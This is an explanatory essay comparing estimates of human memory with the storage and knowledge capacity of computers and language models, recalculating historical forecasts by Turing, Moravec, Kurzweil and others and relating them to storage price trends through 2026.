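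A flat trend also doesn't prove that the models are full. A model needs many exposures to learn a fact, and obscure facts appear rarely. Li found that models recalled the names of prominent institutions and places 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge omit the year it opened. Better training data might therefore let a model of the same size learn more of these facts, at least until it reached the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

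At 9 bits each, all 1,400 answers come to 12,600 bits, which would fit easily into the smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues tested. The score is informative only if the questions are a fair sample of what a model knows, so training on the published questions would invalidate it.

### Using the same parameters several times

A model can also do more reasoning without storing more parameters. An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers once. A looped model sends the result back through the same layers, which adds computation but hardly increases file size. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, named Ouro, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Both use their layers up to four times per token, and a small extra component can stop the loop early for easy tokens.

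The researchers tested whether looping increases knowledge by training small networks of 1 million to 40 million parameters on the same type of invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li had used. Networks with and without loops both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping had no noticeable effect on how many facts they could hold.

It had a large effect on a reasoning task. The networks had to solve arithmetic problems in a number system that wraps around at 23, without writing out intermediate steps. The multiplication table for this system has only 529 entries and takes up about 2,400 bits. But a problem with 24 operations contains 25 numbers, which can take about 10³⁴ combinations of values, so a network can't memorise all the answers. It has to combine the small tables correctly. The results below show the percentage of correct answers at three lengths:

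| Layers stored | Times used | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Using two layers six times takes about as much computation as using twelve different layers once, but requires storing only a sixth as many layers. The looped network was still better at all three lengths. However, six layers used twice did worse than twelve separate layers on problems with 16 operations, scoring 88.5% compared with 94.4%.

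The full-size Ouro models also did well for their parameter count. After further training on reasoning, the 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 71.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of hard science and mathematics problems, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, scored 73.2%. On BeyondAIME, another mathematics test, Ouro scored 34% and Qwen3-4B scored 31%. These comparisons are less conclusive than the small experiments because Ouro and Qwen3 had different training data.

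Ouro's file is smaller than Qwen3-4B's, but Ouro takes more computation to run, because four passes through its 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much as one pass through 5.6 billion. Adding passes doesn't always help, either. The same Ouro model's OlympiadBench score fell to 66.8% with eight passes, twice as many as in training.

Networks much smaller than large language models have solved some of the puzzles in ARC, a test in which a program must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version. An earlier recursive network with 27 million parameters solved about 40% and 5%. Several much larger language models scored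 lower at the time, but the best commercial models have since scored far higher than both networks.

At 32 bits per parameter, the Tiny Recursive Model takes up 28 megabytes. It was trained on puzzles of this type and can't hold a conversation or answer questions about history, so its score is a poor measure of general intelligence. But the model shows that a network can solve unfamiliar puzzles of one kind with very little stored knowledge.

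### Compression, broad knowledge and a small core

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter thinks compressing information well is closely related to intelligence. In 2006 he set up a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, in which the size of the decompression program counts towards the result. He argues that a program needs to understand something about an encyclopedia's contents to predict it well. Block's table rightly fails by this standard, because it is vastly larger than any conversation it could reproduce. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* found that language models that compress text better tend to score higher on other tests.

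Compressed size doesn't distinguish between facts and procedures. Saving nine bits by knowing a founding year counts as much as saving nine bits by following an argument, so two programs could compress a text equally well even if one reasons much better. A defender of Hutter's view could reply that a founding year helps only where that year comes up, while a good method of reasoning helps throughout the collection, so with enough varied text, the program that reasons better should compress it further.

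Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two pioneers of programs based on expert knowledge, argued in the 1980s that such programs perform well mainly because of the knowledge they contain, and that clever reasoning methods matter less. Lenat spent decades on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers could use.

There is a good case that more stored knowledge helps wherever reasoning depends on facts. A program with flawless logic can't determine whether a contract is enforceable without the relevant law. The problem gets worse when an answer requires several facts. If a model recalls each fact 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will recall all three facts for a three-fact answer only 34% of the time. Raising recall to 90% would more than double that, to 73%, without any improvement in reasoning.

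Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, would like to remove most memorised knowledge from a model and keep a "cognitive core" that can think and look up whatever it needs. He has suggested that about a billion parameters might eventually be enough. At 2 bits each, they could hold 2 billion bits, which is still twice Landauer's estimate of everything an adult remembers.

Ouro gives this idea some support, since a model of about that size can do well on difficult mathematics. But Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and nobody tested how well it would reason with its knowledge of the world removed. A search also needs a cue, so a core without any knowledge of time limits on lawsuits may not look one up when a lawyer asks whether her client can still sue over a broken contract.

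## Storage-based estimates recalculated

Suppose two law firms own identical disks. One reports the 1,000 GB on the label, and the other reports the 30 GB of contracts its program can find. The first firm then seems to have about 33 times as much memory.

Comparing a raw figure for a machine with a useful figure for a brain overstates the machine's capacity relative to the brain's. A fair comparison uses raw bits for both, or useful bits for both on the same task. Dividing a useful figure by the encoding efficiency converts it to a raw one. For knowledge in a neural network, 12.5% is a reasonable efficiency to assume, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models held about 2 bits of facts in each 16-bit parameter. At that rate, a billion useful bits need 8 billion raw bits, or 1 GB.

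A mixed comparison can show that a machine has too little memory for a task, but not that it has enough. If the machine's raw capacity is smaller than the number of useful bits the task requires, the machine can't do the task, because efficiency can't exceed 100%.

### A billion bits for the imitation game

Turing (1950) estimated how much memory a computer would need for the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. He defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in. The computer then running at Manchester had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. (Wang and colleagues left out this logarithm when they arrived at 10⁸⁴³² bits for the brain.)

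Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing leaned towards the lower values and believed that most of the space held visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for higher thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing the imitation game well took more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with roughly that much storage would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions.

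Turing's estimate of the work involved shows that the 10⁹ bits the game requires are useful bits. He produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, so 60 people working for fifty years could write about 1.1 billion, provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". But the computer's 10⁹ bits are raw capacity, so they are enough only if the program wastes no space. If only 12.5% of the stored bits were useful, the machine would need 1 GB instead of 125 MB.

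Turing gave the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as 2 × 10⁹ bits. If he allowed 5 to 8 bits per character, the encyclopaedia has 250 to 400 million characters. Shannon estimated a year later that English carries about one bit per character, which would put the encyclopaedia's information content at 250 to 400 million bits. Turing's 10⁹ bits would then hold half of the *Britannica* as uncompressed text, or two and a half to four encyclopaedias of that size with ideal compression.

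An eightfold error makes little difference to Turing's forecast, because he didn't think storage was the obstacle. He called the problem "mainly one of programming" and expected engineers to provide the hardware. By 2000, an ordinary home computer had several gigabytes of disk space, but no program could play the imitation game as well as he had predicted.

Merkle made a similar mixed comparison in 1988. He distrusted synapse counts because they measure raw hardware, and he preferred Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ useful bits. But he then compared that estimate with the hardware in computers, which is as raw a measure as a synapse count. Landauer had been more careful. In a passage that Merkle quotes, he asked what "efficiencies of use" a machine that mimics people should copy.

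At 12.5% efficiency, Landauer's figure would need 1 GB of storage. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a billion bytes as the memory of a supercomputer in 1990. The correction raises Merkle's requirement from an eighth of such a machine's memory to all of it. His conclusion that human abilities might need "little more hardware than we now have" could still hold after this correction, but it would be much less likely to hold if Landauer's tests missed most of what a brain stores.

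### Synapses and computer memory

Moravec compared the brain's raw storage capacity with the raw memory of computers. He assumed ("lets say") that each synapse has enough states to store one byte, and multiplied by 100 trillion synapses to get 100 million megabytes, or 100 TB. Using the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues measured lowers his figure to 59 TB. Moravec thought that computer performance was doubling every 12 months, so on his own assumptions, computers would match the brain's storage only about nine months earlier.

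Moravec thought his estimate of the brain's processing speed supported the memory figure. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina makes a million such detections about ten times a second, which comes to 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). A brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so he estimated its speed at 100 million MIPS. Combined with the memory figure, this gives one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio computers had kept throughout their history. At that ratio, a computer takes about a second to go through its memory once.

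The agreement depends on using a raw storage figure for the brain. With Landauer's 125 MB, the same brain would run through its memory in about a microsecond, unlike any computer Moravec described. The test is also loose, because the ratio would still be within a factor of ten of the usual one if a synapse held one bit instead of eight.

AI Impacts also compared the brain's raw capacity with raw disk capacity when it priced enough disk space for a brain at $300 to $3,000, although it described the brain's contents as "information". Its own synapse count, at 4.7 bits per synapse, gives a raw capacity of 106 to 188 TB, which would have cost about $3,200 to $5,600 in 2015. Comparing useful bits instead lowers the price to 3 cents, enough to buy the disk space for Landauer's billion bits stored at 12.5% efficiency.

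### Kurzweil's chunks

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 estimate mixes bits stored with bits usefully encoded in its figure for humans. He estimated that an expert in any field has mastered about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as chess positions, medical concepts or meanings of words. If professional knowledge is 1% of everything a person knows, the total is 10 million chunks. Based on his experience building programs that stored similar items, he put each chunk at about a million bits. This gives 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 TB.

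The number of chunks describes what people know, while the million bits are the space Kurzweil's programs needed. Using that space to estimate a raw requirement is legitimate only if later programs are equally wasteful. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, about as much information as a novel contains. A chess position needs at most 237 bits, because each of the 64 squares has 13 possible contents (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that everything an adult knows about English comes to about 310 bits per word.

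At 300 bits per chunk, Kurzweil's 10 million chunks hold 3 billion useful bits, three times Landauer's figure. At 12.5% efficiency they would take up 3 GB, about 1/400 of what Kurzweil allowed. 300 bits may be too few, since a chess master also knows which plans suit a position, but it is hard to see how this knowledge could take up as much space as the text of a novel for every position.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹³ bits of RAM by about 2018. He thought the software would take about a decade longer.

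Here are the recalculated estimates. The machine's figure was raw in every case:

| Estimate | Human figure | Original requirement | Recalculated raw requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Useful | 125 MB | 1 GB |
| Merkle, 1988 | Useful | 125 MB | 1 GB |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Useful items, with raw bits for each | 1.25 TB | 3 GB |
| Moravec, 1998 | Raw | 100 TB | 59 TB |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Raw | 10–100 TB | 106–188 TB |

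The estimates based on knowledge now agree within a factor of three, and the two based on synapses roughly do too. But even the closest estimates from the two groups still differ by a factor of about 20,000. Allowing for wasted space in the machine changes an estimate by a factor of eight, which is small compared with the difference between the human estimates.

### The computer that held ten brains

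Correcting for wasted space can also make a computer look better. In *Computers versus Brains*, published in Scientific American, Fischetti wrote that Fujitsu's K supercomputer, then the most powerful in the world, held ten times as much data as a human brain. He also wrote that a cat's brain had 1,000 times the storage of the newest iPad. The largest iPad at the time held 64 GB, so a cat's brain would hold about 64 TB, well within AI Impacts' range for a person.

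The tenfold ratio is reasonable if both figures are raw. But if a brain has 470 trillion raw bits and a person remembers a billion, only one bit in 470,000 counts as useful. A computer with ten times the brain's raw capacity would then hold more useful information than the person if more than one in 4.7 million of its bits were useful, and a few shelves of textbooks would be enough to reach that level.

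The conclusion depends on which tasks count as useful. If skills such as walking and recognising faces count, and they take up most of a brain's capacity, the brain's efficiency is far higher than one in 470,000. A supercomputer full of weather simulations would then hold almost nothing comparable.

### A current model

The parameters of Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI, have been publicly available to download since 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has about a trillion parameters. It is a mixture of experts that uses about 52 billion parameters at each step. It chooses four of its 128 small sub-networks each time and adds one that is always active.

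At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. At the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that researchers have measured in smaller models, it could hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits of information. Whether that is more or less than a human brain holds depends on the human figure:

| Human figure | Bits | The model's raw size in comparison | The model's likely capacity in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
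| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 1.3 million times as large | 160,000–290,000 times as large |
| Everything an adult remembers (Landauer) | 1 billion | 16,000 times | 2,000–3,600 times |
| Seventy years at 10 bits a second, with no forgetting | 15 billion | 1,100 times | 130–240 times |
| 100 trillion synapses, recalling as well as a Hopfield network | 14 trillion | 1.1 times | 14–26% |
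| AI Impacts, low estimate (10 TB) | 80 trillion | 20% | 2.5–4.5% |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits | 470 trillion | 3.4% | 0.4–0.8% |
| AI Impacts, high estimate (100 TB) | 800 trillion | 2% | 0.3–0.5% |

A writer can use Landauer's figure to argue that AI has far surpassed human memory, or the 100 TB figure to argue that it has barely started, without getting any number wrong.

The last three human figures are raw, so the matching comparison is with the model's raw size. That is 2% to 20% of a 10 to 100 TB brain, rather than the 0.3% to 4.5% in the last column. The first four figures match the last column better, though not perfectly. Landauer measured what people had actually learned, while 2 to 3.6 trillion bits is what a model of this size could learn under good conditions. The Hopfield figure, like the model's, is a limit on what a network could recall, and the brain's limit is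 higher.

Nobody has measured how much knowledge Mistral Large 4 holds. It is 2,000 times as large as the biggest model Allen-Zhu and Li trained, and junk in the training data could greatly reduce the amount. But even at 0.05 bits per parameter, their worst result with junk, the model would hold 50 billion bits, or 50 times Landauer's figure. It would match his figure of a billion bits only if each parameter held a thousandth of a bit.

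The model therefore probably stores more facts than any person can recall in a test. Its range of languages also suggests this, since Mistral describes it as fluent in more than 160. At 12.5 million bits each, 160 languages would take up 2 billion bits, or 0.1% of the model's likely capacity, and less if translations of a word share one stored meaning.

Neither estimate of human memory works well as a threshold for intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold three times as much as Landauer estimated for an adult, but it had trouble keeping a story consistent for a page. A model would need 50 trillion 16-bit parameters to fill the higher estimate, 100 TB. The largest open model in Li's tests had 1.6 trillion, and models of about that size already answer many graduate-level science questions correctly.

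### From a capacity error to a date error

Forecasters who use storage usually want a date, such as the year when enough memory for a human-level mind will cost $1,000. If the price of storage falls tenfold every T years, an error in the required capacity becomes an error in the date. A requirement that is k times too small makes the storage look k times too cheap, and the price needs some extra time to fall by that factor:

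date error in years = T × log₁₀(k)

AI Impacts calculated T from two sets of historical prices. In one, the price of hard drive space fell by about six and a half orders of magnitude between 1985 and 2015. In the other, which includes older kinds of storage, the price of storage fell by thirteen orders of magnitude between 1955 and 2015. Both give a T of 4.6 years.

With this T, overlooking an eightfold loss of capacity makes a forecast about 4 years too early, since log₁₀ 8 ≈ 0.9 and 4.6 × 0.9 ≈ 4.1. A millionfold error moves the date by about 28 years. Because prices fall exponentially, people who made wild guesses about the brain's memory could get dates within a working lifetime of one another.

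AI Impacts' 100 TB cost $3,000 in 2015. Landauer's 125 MB is 800,000 times smaller, so on the average trend it would have cost $3,000 about 27 years earlier, in 1988, the year of Merkle's article. At 12.5% efficiency, the date becomes 1992. The memory tests therefore imply that hardware for a human-level mind became affordable in 1988 or 1992, and the synapse counts imply 2015, but human-level AI didn't arrive in any of those years.

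### What storage prices have done since

The formula works only if prices fall steadily, but AI Impacts had already noticed in 2015 that they had hardly dropped since 2011. Kretzschmar buys hard drives for his home server almost every year, and his receipts show that he paid $18.00 per terabyte in November 2018, $14.58 in October 2020 and $14.29 in November 2021. The price was $12.50 in 2024 and $27.50 in 2026.

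From AI Impacts' $30 in 2015 to Kretzschmar's $12.50 in 2024, the price fell by a factor of only 2.4. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 25 years. The two prices come from different sources, so this is a rough figure, but Kretzschmar's receipts from 2018 to 2024 give an even slower rate of 38 years. A slow fall in prices makes every error in capacity more expensive:

| Error in required capacity | Date error if T is 4.6 years | Date error if T is 25 years |
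|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (8 bits per synapse instead of 4.7) | 1 year | 6 years |
| 8 times (16 bits per parameter instead of 2) | 4 years | 23 years |
| 400 times (Kurzweil's chunks) | 12 years | 65 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 28 years | 150 years |

If the historical trend had continued after 2015, a terabyte would have cost about 10 cents by late 2026, and storage for the 100 TB brain about $10. At Kretzschmar's latest price, that storage costs $2,750. From 2015 to November 2026, the price fell by only 8%. At that rate, the next tenfold fall would take about 300 years, but this figure is not credible because the formula breaks down when prices stop falling.

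The recent rise is mainly due to data centres for AI. Construction spending on US data centres was $4.4 billion in June 2026, five times as much as in November 2022, according to Census Bureau figures in Our World in Data's *The price of computer storage has fallen exponentially since the 1950s*. That covers only the buildings, not the servers and drives inside them.

Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* described the increase between September 2025 and January 2026, when a 24 TB drive cost $500. The rise was uneven, and one reader reported buying two 26 TB drives in late November for $249.99 each, less than $10 per terabyte. By September 2026, Engadget reported that hard drives and solid-state drives had doubled in price.

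These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but a longer series that is adjusted shows the same reversal. In *Niall's virtual diary archives*, Niall (2026) has compared how much storage a dollar buys each June since 2012. In June 2026, he found that prices for both kinds of drive had returned to the levels of earlier years. He considers these prices unsustainable but thinks they might last another year.

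Hard drives may stay expensive for longer than solid-state drives, which SlashGear expects to start getting cheaper in late 2027. SlashGear's *When Could SSD And HDD Prices Finally Come Down?* reports that the hard drive manufacturer Seagate has already allocated almost all its production through 2027, with about 90% of its capacity going to data centres. Western Digital, a competitor, has agreements through 2028.

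Fast server storage costs far more than either kind of consumer drive. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* puts a 30 TB drive at $22,600, or about $750 per terabyte. At that price, storage for the brain's estimated 100 TB would cost about $75,000.

Disk prices rose in 2026 because companies were buying so many disks to build AI, so estimates based on disk prices put human-level AI further away than before.

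### When raw capacity is the right measure

Raw capacity sets an upper limit on how much useful information a computer can hold. The Manchester computer could hold 165,000 bits, while Mollica and Piantadosi's lowest estimate for an adult's knowledge of English is 790,000 bits. Even with perfect encoding, the machine could have held only about a fifth of that without more storage. Turing was right to ask for a larger machine, and he could have known this without estimating how efficiently it encoded information.

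Raw capacity is also the right measure for a whole-brain emulation, a program that would simulate a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person does. The program would have to store every detail that affects how the neurons fire, including synapses that store no memories, because leaving one out could change the simulated person's behaviour. An emulation built from Landauer's billion bits might do well in a picture-recognition test, but it would lack the information needed to walk.

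How much storage a brain emulation needs depends on how much detail matters, which nobody knows. Kurzweil allowed about 10,000 bits for each of 100 trillion connections, to record their pattern and the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals. The total is 10¹⁸ bits (125,000 TB), which is 100,000 times his estimate for the knowledge in a brain. At $27.50 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $3.4 million.

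A simpler record would contain only which neurons are connected and how strongly. Listing 1,000 partners for each of 100 billion neurons takes about 350 TB, and storing the strengths at 4.7 bits each adds 59 TB. The disks for this would cost about $11,000. The images needed to find the connections would take up far more space. Researchers at Harvard and Google needed 1,400 TB for images of a millionth of a brain, so images of a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion TB and cost about $38 billion to store, unless the program discarded them as it went along.

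Running the emulation would probably be harder than storing it. If every synapse takes up one byte and the program reads all 100 trillion of them 100 times a second, it has to read 10¹⁶ bytes a second. That is what 10,000 high-end gaming graphics cards together can read from their own memory.

### What forecasters measure now

Few current AI forecasts rely on storage. Forecasters more often extrapolate the computation used in training, models' test scores, or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Some also ask experts for predictions.

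Computation has a similar problem to storage, because a better training method can get more out of each operation. Tests don't require an estimate of encoding efficiency. If a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it, it gets the answer wrong and its score falls. But a score covers only the tasks in the test, and it can be too high if the answers were in the training data.
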